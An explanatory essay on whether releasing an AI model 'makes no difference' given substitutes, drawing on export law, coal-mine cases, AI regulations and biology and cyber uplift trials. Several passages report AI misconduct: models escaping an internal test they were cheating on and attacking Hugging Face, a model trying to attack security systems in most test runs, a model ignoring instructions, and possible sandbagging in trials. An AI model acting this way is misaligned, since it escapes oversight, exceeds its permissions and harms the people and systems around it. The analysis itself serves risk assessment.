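This mistake is easy to make when reading published tests. UK AISI and CAISI, for instance, switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. That is the right way to measure ability, but the public cannot use those models with the safeguards off.

### Substitutes that someone can withdraw

A hosted substitute may not stay available. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 in 2026, and that users around the world regained access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. A company can also shut down its own hosted model or tighten its filters overnight.

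Developers cannot withdraw open weights once they have published them. If a developer publishes weights because a hosted model already offers the same thing, and the hosted model is later shut down, the weights stay available but the justification no longer holds. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month, with the chances of success used in the first example. The release adds 1.3 successes a month while the hosted substitute is running and 4 a month afterwards. If the substitute closes after six months, the release adds about 32 successes over the year, twice the 16 that the developer would have forecast by assuming the substitute would stay available.

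An open-weight substitute is more reliable in this respect. GLM-5.3 will be as easy to copy in 2030 as it is now, so a developer who can show that it is equivalent to the new model doesn't have to worry about the substitute disappearing. The drawback is that the new model's weights will also remain available, and people will be able to combine them with whatever is developed later.

### A substitute that is only expected

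A release adds harm until a substitute arrives, even if a rival will soon have the same abilities. Developers sometimes use that forecast to argue that holding back would only delay the inevitable. If 100 attacks are attempted each month and the release makes four more of them succeed, releasing the model five months before any substitute adds 5 × 4 = 20 successful attacks. If the substitute is perfect, the release adds no more after those 20.

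For most crimes, the attacks a model enables before a rival releases a similar one add to the total, because the attacks that would have followed the rival's release still happen. Harm is brought forward only when it can happen just once, as with the theft of a particular secret or an attack so alarming that everyone fixes the weakness afterwards.

The result also depends on the forecast. If the developer expects a substitute in three months and it takes nine, the release adds 36 successes rather than 12. Developers who want to launch have an incentive to believe that a rival will soon release a substitute.

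Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 shows how a developer can use the months before substitutes appear. In April, it announced the model as the first that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected technology companies and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations and forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

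The first open model came sooner. By 29 September, Fasano and colleagues were describing GLM-5.3 as a model with similarly strong abilities and no meaningful safeguards. By their count, five months had passed since the Mythos announcement. In that time, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software.

However, finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody fixes it, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck. The number of flaws repaired before GLM-5.3 arrived would therefore measure what the delay achieved better than the number found. The restriction also excluded many defenders. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need tools of this kind, but only about 200 had been admitted by June. A public release would have equipped many more of them, along with attackers.

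Some observers doubted that there was a lead to exploit. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported on two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the flaw analyses Anthropic had showcased. People who thought Anthropic was being too cautious were making the usual no-difference defence on its behalf. But analysing a flaw is easier than finding it unaided and building an attack on it. Kimi K3, released three months later, still could not complete any of the hardest browser attacks.

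In a post that he reconsiders in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that the increase would have looked like an acceleration rather than a step change. As evidence, he noted that little seemed to have changed in the month or so after GLM-5.3's weights came out.

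Soon afterwards, a wave of disclosures revealed critical flaws in widely used software. People called it "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and he concedes that "fine" may understate the period of instability ahead. He also points out that a working browser attack is only one step in harming someone, since the attacker must still, for example, get the victim to visit a malicious website.

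GLM-5.3's quiet first month is weak evidence about what a leak in April would have done, though, because defenders had been using Mythos for months by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. In April they would have had no head start. The arithmetic above also predicts an acceleration, so the disagreement is about how many attacks would have happened in the extra months and how bad they would have been.

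The question remains after the substitute arrives, because the best closed models have improved by then. In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder simulation in every run they completed. This simulation had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. An open-weight model that has caught up with April's best is therefore a poor substitute for December's, and a developer at the new frontier again has a lead of some months that it can use or give away.

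### Accidents and loss of control

When nobody intends the harm, nobody is looking for a substitute, and the premise is weaker.

Suppose a new chatbot gains a million users, and each year one user in 100,000 has a serious accident with it, such as following dangerous health advice, for a total of 10 accidents. If 60% of the users would otherwise have used an equally faulty rival, 6 of the accidents would have happened anyway and the release adds 4. The substitution rate here depends on ordinary customers. Many of them choose a new product because it is convenient, cheap or built into something they already own, and would otherwise have used no chatbot. Williams and colleagues suggest that harms from the way AI reshapes institutions and incentives might also grow with each additional deployment.

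The premise that one model replaces another fits loss of control even less well. A hacker gains little more from ten equally capable models than from one. But if each model has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the risks add up much as they did for two models, and the tenth adds 0.9 percentage points.

The risks may not be fully independent. If two models shared a flaw and would fail in the same circumstances, the second would add less to the chance of at least one failure. Tse and colleagues describe how this could arise when many applications rely on a few open-weight models. They count it as a danger because a shared flaw can make many systems fail at once. The overlap therefore raises the damage that each failure could do.

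On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI then revealed that two of its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from an internal test on which they were trying to cheat. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other had not been released. No attacker had chosen these models over a rival's, so it made no difference to Hugging Face that other developers had models just as good at hacking.

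The incident also shows that holding back a release cannot prevent every harm, since a model can escape before anyone outside the company has used it. OpenAI therefore now treats malicious users and a model's own unauthorised actions as separate dangers, and considers the second during internal development as well as at release.

A developer whose model matches a rival's on hacking benchmarks still knows almost nothing about which of the two is more likely to act on its own, which is the second danger. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs. Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests.

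A release can reduce accidents if the new model replaces a less safe one. The results above suggest that unauthorised actions would become rarer if OpenAI moved every user from Sol to Astra and switched Sol off. OpenAI could do that because it hosts both models. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot make people stop running the old one.

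## Laws that ask whether something is already available

Exporters and fuel companies used the no-difference defence long before AI developers did. An exporter may argue that its customer can buy the same machine from a foreign rival, and a mining company may argue that if it does not sell coal to steelmakers, they will burn another company's. Officials and judges have had to decide what evidence such a claim needs and what follows if it is true.

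### Foreign availability in US export controls

US export law has a formal procedure for the exporter's version. A company that needs a licence to sell an item abroad can argue that the control is pointless because foreign buyers can get the item elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 768*, the part of the export regulations on "foreign availability", lists four criteria, and a claim must satisfy them all:

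- **Available in fact.** The country in question makes the item or can get it from a third country.
- **Non-US source.** The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** There is enough foreign supply to make the US control ineffective. For "controlled countries", a list that includes China and Russia, this means enough to meet the country's military needs.
- **Comparable quality.** The foreign item is alike in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life, and in any other attribute relevant to the reason for the control.

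The procedure covers only national security controls. The claimant must supply "reasonable evidence", meaning relevant and credible information such as sales receipts, a sample of the foreign item or an independent laboratory's comparison. One piece of evidence is usually not enough, even for a single criterion. The Bureau then gathers its own evidence, including intelligence, and makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Commerce, who must decide within four months of the start of the assessment.

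If the Secretary finds that foreign availability exists, the government removes the licence requirement or approves the licence it had refused, unless it has a foreign policy reason not to. The President can override the finding if lifting the control would harm national security. An override lasts six months and can be extended by twelve. During that time, the government must negotiate with the supplying country to end the supply. If the talks fail, the government lifts the control.

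The procedure therefore treats a substitute as something a government might be able to remove. This approach can't work for GLM-5.3, because nobody can recall its weights, but it might work for a model that a rival has announced and not yet published.

Because the substitute must come from a non-US source, two American exporters cannot each escape a control by pointing to the other. The government can control both. A regulator with authority over labs A and B could reject their defences for the same reason.

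Under another provision, an item ordinarily does not count as available to a non-controlled country if buyers there can get it only under a licence from a government that cooperates with US controls. By analogy, a hosted model with strict user checks would not count as a substitute for downloadable weights.

The regulation also guards against small sales adding up. When the Secretary approves a refused licence because of foreign availability, the approval covers only the items, countries and quantities in the application. The Secretary will not approve a sale that would itself defeat the control, and exporters are not supposed to use a series of licences to deliver enough to defeat it.

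Thinking Machines would have done fairly well under these criteria when it released Inkling. GLM-5.2 was available to download, came from a Chinese developer and could supply any number of users. Comparable quality would have been the hardest criterion to meet, because it covers every attribute relevant to the control. For a dangerous model, those would include how easily an attacker could run it and how often it refused requests.

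Part 768 was still in force on 26 June 2026, but it is out of date. Its list of controlled countries includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have been in NATO for over 20 years, and it provides for consultations with COCOM, a Cold War export-control group that disbanded in 1994. In 2018, Congress repealed most of the statute that Part 768 cites as its authority. Part 768 is more useful as a carefully drafted test than as a procedure an AI developer could expect to use.

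### Coal from somewhere else

The defence did badly when the US Bureau of Land Management (BLM) used it. BLM, which leases federal land to mining companies, approved four coal leases in Wyoming to extend the life of two mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning their coal would release roughly 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to about 6% of US emissions in 2008. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to compare a project's environmental effects with those of the alternatives, including doing nothing. BLM concluded that refusing the leases would not change emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

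In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected what it called the "perfect substitution assumption", that other mines would replace any coal left unmined. The bureau had no data on whether other mines could easily replace 230 million tons a year, or at what price. The court also held that the assumption was irrational in itself, because a smaller supply raises the price and a higher price makes power companies burn less coal. The bureau had written that the replacement coal would cost more, and a government energy forecast it relied on included a scenario in which coal cost 52% more and the country used 16% less of it.

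The environmental groups that sued won little. The court ordered BLM to redo the comparison but left the leases in place, and companies were already mining three of the four tracts. The Act lets an agency choose the more harmful option if it discloses its reasons and they are rational, so BLM could have estimated the substitution correctly and still issued the same leases.

### How much of the gap other suppliers fill

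Economists have a simple formula for the effect that BLM assumed away. When a supplier withdraws, the price rises until buyers have cut back and other suppliers have expanded by enough to close the gap. Let *Ed* be the percentage by which buyers cut their use when the price rises by 1%, and *Es* the percentage by which other suppliers raise their output. These are the absolute elasticities of demand and supply. If the price rises by *x*%, buyers cut back by *Ed* × *x*% and suppliers add *Es* × *x*%, so the buyers' share of the adjustment is:

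Fall in consumption per unit withdrawn = *Ed* / (*Ed* + *Es*)

The formula holds for withdrawals that are small compared with the market. The forecast in the Wyoming case implies an *Ed* of roughly 16/52, or 0.3. Suppose *Es* is 0.6 and a mine producing 10 million tons a year closes. Consumption falls by 0.3/0.9, or one third, of the lost output. Other mines supply an extra 6.7 million tons, and 3.3 million stay in the ground. If *Es* were only 0.2, consumption would fall by 60% of the lost output, and if it were 1.2, by 20%. BLM would be right only if buyers ignored the price or other mines could expand without limit at no extra cost.

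This is a special case of the calculation for partial substitutes. If model B is exactly as good as model A, a release adds harm only through the attackers who would not have switched. Their share, 1 − *s*, corresponds to *Ed* / (*Ed* + *Es*) in a fuel market.

### The Rocky Hill mine

In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning*, a mining company asked the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) to approve a new coal mine at Rocky Hill in Australia. Planning law required the court to consider the mine's likely impacts and "the public interest". The company's economist argued that if Australia did not supply this steelmaking coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, and emissions would be at least as high.

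Chief Judge Brian Preston rejected the argument. He was not certain that those countries would approve new mines, since they might follow Australia's lead instead, and the company had no evidence about the prices that would determine how much coal others supplied. He also found the argument's logic flawed, since an unacceptable impact does not "become acceptable because a hypothetical and uncertain alternative development" might cause it too.

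As Preston worded it, that last point would count less against an AI developer than it might seem, because GLM-5.3 is neither hypothetical nor uncertain. But he also wrote that the impact remains unacceptable wherever it is caused, and this would apply even if the substitute were certain. It amounts to rejecting premise 4 of the no-difference defence, that an act needs no restriction if it leaves the outcome the same.

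The judgment is less consistent about the facts. Preston found that other Australian mines, existing or already approved, could meet the demand for this kind of coal. He concluded from this that steelmakers did not need Rocky Hill and that mining was unlikely to move abroad. But if those mines filled the whole gap, steelmakers would burn as much coal without Rocky Hill as with it. The two findings are compatible if the other mines would charge more, so that steelmakers would use somewhat less coal, but the court did not estimate how much less.

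The climate argument also did not decide the case. Preston thought the mine's planning, visual and social impacts were a better reason to refuse it, and sufficient on their own. The judgment still had some influence. According to *Gloucester Resources case*, an online summary, a state planning commission rejected the large Bylong coal project later in 2019 on similar climate reasoning.

### Shell and other companies' fuel

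A substitution argument did help Shell. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the company to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning the fuel it sold, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in *Shell plc v Milieudefensie* (2024). The appeal judges agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but they found no scientific consensus on a percentage that would apply to an individual company. That was enough to dismiss the claim about customers' emissions, and the judges gave substitution as an additional reason.

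Under the Dutch Civil Code, claimants must have a sufficient interest in what they ask for. The court tested this by comparing what would happen with and without the order against Shell. About two thirds of the customer emissions Shell reported came from oil and gas that other companies had produced and Shell had resold. Shell could obey the order by reselling less, and the producers would then sell the same fuel through another trader. Shell's expert cited Enron, an energy trader whose 2001 bankruptcy affected the spot market for oil for only a few months.

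Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, answered with research suggesting that if the United States stopped issuing new extraction licences, world fossil fuel consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for every unit of lost US production. The court did not dispute that limiting production could reduce emissions. But it held that limiting one company's sales was different, because other traders could take over sales more easily than other producers could replace lost output. It also found the argument that an order might discourage other investors too speculative, whereas Preston had given weight to the chance that other countries would follow Australia.

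The same distinction applies to AI. A company that rents out GLM-5.3 on its own servers is roughly like Shell's resale business, because its customers can find another host or download the weights. Z.ai was like a producer when it first published the weights.

The cases also differed in who had to prove what. BLM and the Australian mining company had to support their claims that other coal would fill the gap. In The Hague, the environmental groups had to show that the order would reduce emissions. Evidence about substitution is usually thin, so whoever has to produce it is likely to lose. For example, nobody has good data on how many criminals would switch models. Most no-difference defences would probably fail if developers had to prove the substitution rate and succeed if regulators had to disprove it.

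### Later rulings

The Wyoming case would be harder for a US project's opponents to win today. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies in environmental reviews. It held that the agency approving a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah did not have to assess the effects of the extra drilling and refining, because those were separate projects. The ruling did not address substitution, and an agency could still lose if its assumption contradicted its own evidence. But if an agency can leave emissions from separate projects out of its review, it does not need to claim that they would happen anyway.

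Courts in other countries are still striking down approvals. On 13 November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the production approvals for three oilfields. In *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, Green (2026) sees both advances and setbacks in the judgment's requirements for environmental assessments.

The Shell case is also still pending. The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026, and Shell again argued that a binding target would be ineffective, according to Alliance News' *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). A judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026).

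### Where models differ from coal

When a coal mine closes, other mines have to spend money to replace its output. If Thinking Machines had never published Inkling, GLM-5.2 would be no scarcer or more expensive. Anyone can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, so one open-weight model can supply every attacker. In the formula, *Es* is practically infinite, and withdrawing a supplier changes nothing. As far as quantity goes, an AI developer therefore has a stronger case for claiming perfect substitution than BLM had.

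Coal of a given grade burns much the same whoever mines it, but two models can differ greatly in what they can do and how often they refuse. An attacker who has to switch models mainly faces extra setup time and failed attempts, not extra expense. A court could ask a developer much the same questions as the Tenth Circuit asked BLM, but it would ask for hours of work and success rates rather than the tonnages and prices that BLM should have supplied.

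Regulators also have less chance to correct a mistake once model weights are public. Under Part 768, the government can restore a control if the foreign supply that justified lifting it disappears. Doing so can stop further exports of a machine tool, but people can still copy the weights.

### Which substitutes count under AI rules

AI rules have started to include comparisons of this kind, and they differ in what they accept as a substitute.

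| Rule | What can serve as the comparison | What it can do for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Public sources, including smaller AI models | Take a harm outside the law |
| California's SB 53 | Public sources other than foundation models | Take a risk outside the law |
| EU Code, on security | A more capable open-weight model | Remove the security duty |
| EU Code, on safety | A reference model with acceptable risk | Allow lighter review |

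California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a law that lets companies design their own practices and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information a model provides if the public can get that information in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model".

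Those last words set a baseline close to having no AI. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, so the comparison is with websites, books and similar sources, not with GLM-5.3 or any other chatbot. A developer therefore cannot drop a biological risk from its published framework just because an open-weight rival gives the same instructions.

The exclusion also covers only information, so it does little for a developer whose model can carry out a cyberattack itself. Its weakness is that if somebody posts a chatbot's answers on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model. The baseline could then rise with each new model, though only as fast as people publish the models' answers.

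SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a "covered model" or its derivatives. Covered models were, broadly, those that cost over $100 million to train and used an enormous amount of computation. This exclusion was looser than SB 53's in one respect, because a smaller model could have counted as a source. It was stricter in another, because a method buried in specialist journals is public but not reasonably accessible to most people. The exclusion also mattered more under SB 1047, which, unlike SB 53, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

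Singer and colleagues note that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow it closely, so a rival's model probably does not count as a source there either.

### The EU Code's comparisons

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's security commitment, which is mainly about preventing the theft of weights, does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the Code, likewise requires strong security only for models that are "not inferior" in this sense.

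Exempting models that are inferior to open-weight ones is one of the better uses of the no-difference defence. A thief gains little by stealing weights that are worse than free ones, and anyone able to steal them could download the free model instead, which is permanently available and has no filters. But "inferior" is hard to define when models have uneven abilities. A model could trail Kimi K3.1 Pro on general tests and still be better at designing pathogens, which would make its weights well worth stealing. The exemption makes sense only if the open-weight model is at least as good at every dangerous task.

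The security baseline also moves quickly. Open-weight models currently lag leading models by 93 days, so if general scores set the baseline, the Code would let a developer stop protecting a leading model's weights about three months after release.

For safety, the Code instead lets a developer give a model a lighter review if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In METR's template, such a model can skip the full reassessment otherwise due every six months, and the developer does not have to give independent evaluators access to it. But the reference model must generally have passed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to make the comparison.

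These conditions exclude most of what the no-difference defence relies on. A developer could not justify a release by citing a rival's dangerous model that is already available, because the danger would disqualify that model as a reference. The rule resembles the European transport standard of "at least as good", but also requires the old system to have been acceptable. The exception for models that predate the Code is less strict, although a developer with reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable may not use such a model as a reference.

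Williams and colleagues think the Code appears to allow comparisons with open models for security, but find it less clear whether developers may compare their models with competitors' models for safety. In practice, a developer will rarely know enough about a competitor's closed model to use it as a reference. Developers can inspect open-weight models much more thoroughly, but an open-weight model with dangerous abilities is the least likely to be judged safe.

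## Measuring what a release adds

To compare its model with a rival's, a developer has to estimate counterfactual uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with whatever they would otherwise have used. Some researchers give people a task and compare their performance with and without a model. Others test the models themselves, or calculate expected harm from experts' estimates. Most published trials compare AI with no AI, which is rarely the comparison needed to support the defence that a release makes no difference.

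### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the work of making a virus. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

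The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters, and also with AI more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Citing the trial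 as proof that AI doesn't help novices overstates its findings.

The effect looks much larger when people work at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

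These two results are compatible, because answering a hard question about laboratory work is different from doing the work. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies, and recommends reporting uplift separately for users with different levels of expertise. Otherwise, a developer could cite the 1.42 to reassure people, or a critic could cite the 4.16 to alarm them, even though neither figure measures the developer's own model.

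Developers' own trials are usually smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic that had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. It also lists an Anthropic trial in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports a different series of Anthropic trials, which scored the protocols that participants produced. Uplift was 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, just short of the twofold level Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that these figures come from small samples and have no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be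 noise. A model might also detect that it is in a trial and give less help than it could.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports the largest study by headcount. The study divided 527 red teams, groups acting as attackers, among three conditions covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sixty-seven experts assessed the results double-blind. Uplift was below the study's threshold overall, slightly above it for radiological weapons, and of least concern for biological ones.

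### A rival's model as the control

Suppose 5% of novices succeed at some task with the internet alone, 10% with the best existing model and 12% with a new one. A trial with an internet-only control group would show an uplift of 7 percentage points. But people who already have the existing model gain only 2 points from the new one, and collecting more data from the internet-only group would not reveal this.

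If existing models are no worse than having no model, the trial puts an upper limit of 7 points on what the release adds. A limit near zero would show that the release adds little, without any test of a rival model. The laboratory trial's limit was much higher, since its interval for a typical task reaches 2.62. That trial also gave participants several companies' models at once, so it measured what AI as a whole added in mid-2025.

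Two trials with the same kind of control group allow a rough indirect comparison between models. Anthropic found that Opus 4 users scored 153% higher than people without AI (2.53 times as high), and Sonnet 4 users scored 70% higher (1.70 times). If both were measured against the same control group, Opus 4 users scored about 49% higher than Sonnet 4 users (2.53/1.70). Few published results allow even a rough comparison, because tasks and scoring differ between trials.

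*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rare trial that used a rival's model as the control. Before launching Beam, its developer gave 20 novices five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Each participant could use only one model, either Beam or the open-weight Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. If the group had ten members, that score raised its average from about 1.1 to about 6.6.

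The report concludes from this that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift directly, although the low scores in the Kimi K3 group give the claim some support. The outlier also deserves attention, because when a single success could kill many people, one capable novice among ten matters more than the group's average.

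One advantage of using a rival model as the control is that Beam's developer could hide each model's identity from participants behind an alias. Participants in the other trials knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Zhang and colleagues note that no placebo for a language model exists.

The main obstacle is sample size. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the 5% significance level), distinguishing a 5% rate from a 12% rate takes about 250 people per group, and distinguishing 10% from 12% takes about 3,800. The closer the substitute is to the new model, the larger the trial has to be, so the defence that a release makes no difference is hardest to test when it is most plausible.

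A good trial would have three groups. The first would use only the internet, the second would also use every existing model, and the third would use all of these plus the new model. The gap between the second and third groups would be the uplift from the release, including any gain from combining models. With a realistic number of volunteers, though, the trial could probably rule out only a large gap.

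### Testing the models directly

Running two models on the same test is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of novices. Wallace and colleagues ran the same tests on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and on other models. They first fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss increased the biological ability available to the public only slightly, if at all. Both results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

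These comparisons use different baselines. OpenAI's High level for biology, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, concerns help to novices relative to the "tools available in 2021". Because o3 had not reached that level, a gpt-oss score below o3's is indirect evidence about risk relative to 2021. The comparison with open-weight rivals uses a baseline that changes as new models are released. OpenAI was right to look at both, but o3 was not much of a substitute for gpt-oss, because people could use o3 only through OpenAI's service and with its safeguards.

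The study is stronger evidence than a test of the model as published. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could get out of a model, while simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound. That upper bound still depends on the testers' skill and budget. Somebody in 2027 can fine-tune the same weights with better methods, or connect them to tools that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests.

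The comparison is also fair only if rival models get the same treatment. Suppose a developer fine-tunes its own model for hacking but tests a rival model as published. If the two score equally, the rival model would probably have done better with the same fine-tuning, so the developer has overstated what its own model adds. That error is on the safe side, but a developer that fine-tuned only the rival model could make almost any release look harmless.

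Even a fair test measures what models can do, which may differ from what people can do with them. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. If novices use only part of what either model can do, a large benchmark gap between the models may make little difference to them. But the difference could also be larger than the scores indicate if the better model explains itself more clearly to beginners.

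Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations don't systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and proprietary models. They recommend repeating the affected tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training data, tools or form of release. Comparisons with alternatives would also need repeating when those alternatives change.

### How long an attack takes

A test score does not translate directly into a number of attacks. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to get from one to the other in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an imaginary developer whose hosted model could help novices cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed.

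The calculation starts with a curve, *p*(*t*), which is an attacker's chance of success after spending time *t* on the attack. A better model raises the curve. Experts also estimate *f*(*t*), the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep trying. With *a* attempts a year and damage *D* per success, the yearly risk is:

Risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The model's uplift is the risk with the model deployed minus the risk without it. To account for safeguards, the developer estimates how much they slow an attacker down. It pays a red team to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long this takes, adding time for banned accounts. If safeguards turn one month's work into two, an attacker who spends two months on the model with the safeguards has the same chance of success as one who spends a month on the model without them.

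The next table gives an invented example. Half of the attackers give up after one month, 30% after two and 20% after four. Safeguards double the time any task takes.

| What attackers use | Success after 1 month | After 2 months | After 4 months | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0.9 |
| New model with safeguards | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1.1 |
| Rival model without safeguards | 1% | 3% | 8% | 3.0 |
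| New model without safeguards | 1% | 4% | 10% | 3.7 |

Compared with no AI, releasing the new model adds 0.2 successes per 100 attempts with safeguards and 2.8 without, so the safeguards prevent 2.6. If every attacker already has the rival model, the release adds nothing with safeguards and 0.7 without, so the safeguards prevent only 0.7. A developer would use this smaller figure to argue for dropping them.

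Clymer and colleagues leave some doubt about which of these comparisons they intend. They describe the baseline as the existing level of risk if the developer does not deploy its assistant, but they label it "No AI assistant deployed", which means the same thing only if no rival assistant exists. Their formula works with either baseline, so a developer who uses it should state which curve it subtracted.

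They also simulate what happens if somebody finds a method that defeats all the safeguards at once. In their example, risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, because attackers need time to use the method. A developer who can fix or restrict the model within one month would therefore keep risk below that level. This argument doesn't apply to open weights, because the developer cannot restrict them once they are released.

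The model rests on six assumptions, including that the number of attempts stays fixed and that AI affects risk only through the time an attack takes. Clymer and colleagues say some of the six are false, but they think a developer can make all of them cautious. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Its most useful output may be the list of things a developer would have to measure.

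### Asking experts

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses benchmark scores as its evidence of uplift, partly because a trial applies to one model and soon goes out of date. Researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty, then ask experts questions such as how likely a criminal group is to complete one step of an attack if a given task is the hardest its AI can reliably solve. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and then answer again. The researchers combine the second answers and run simulations to estimate a range for the total risk.

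They also tested whether reviewers would notice bad numbers in the estimates for a world without AI. They gave a security expert twelve probabilities, three of them falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one person, and he could check the figures against some historical record, which nobody can do for estimates of AI uplift.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts worked on only one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the others, the researchers asked a language model to play five experts with different backgrounds. The results indicated that the best AI of 2025 raised the risk for seven of the nine kinds of attack.

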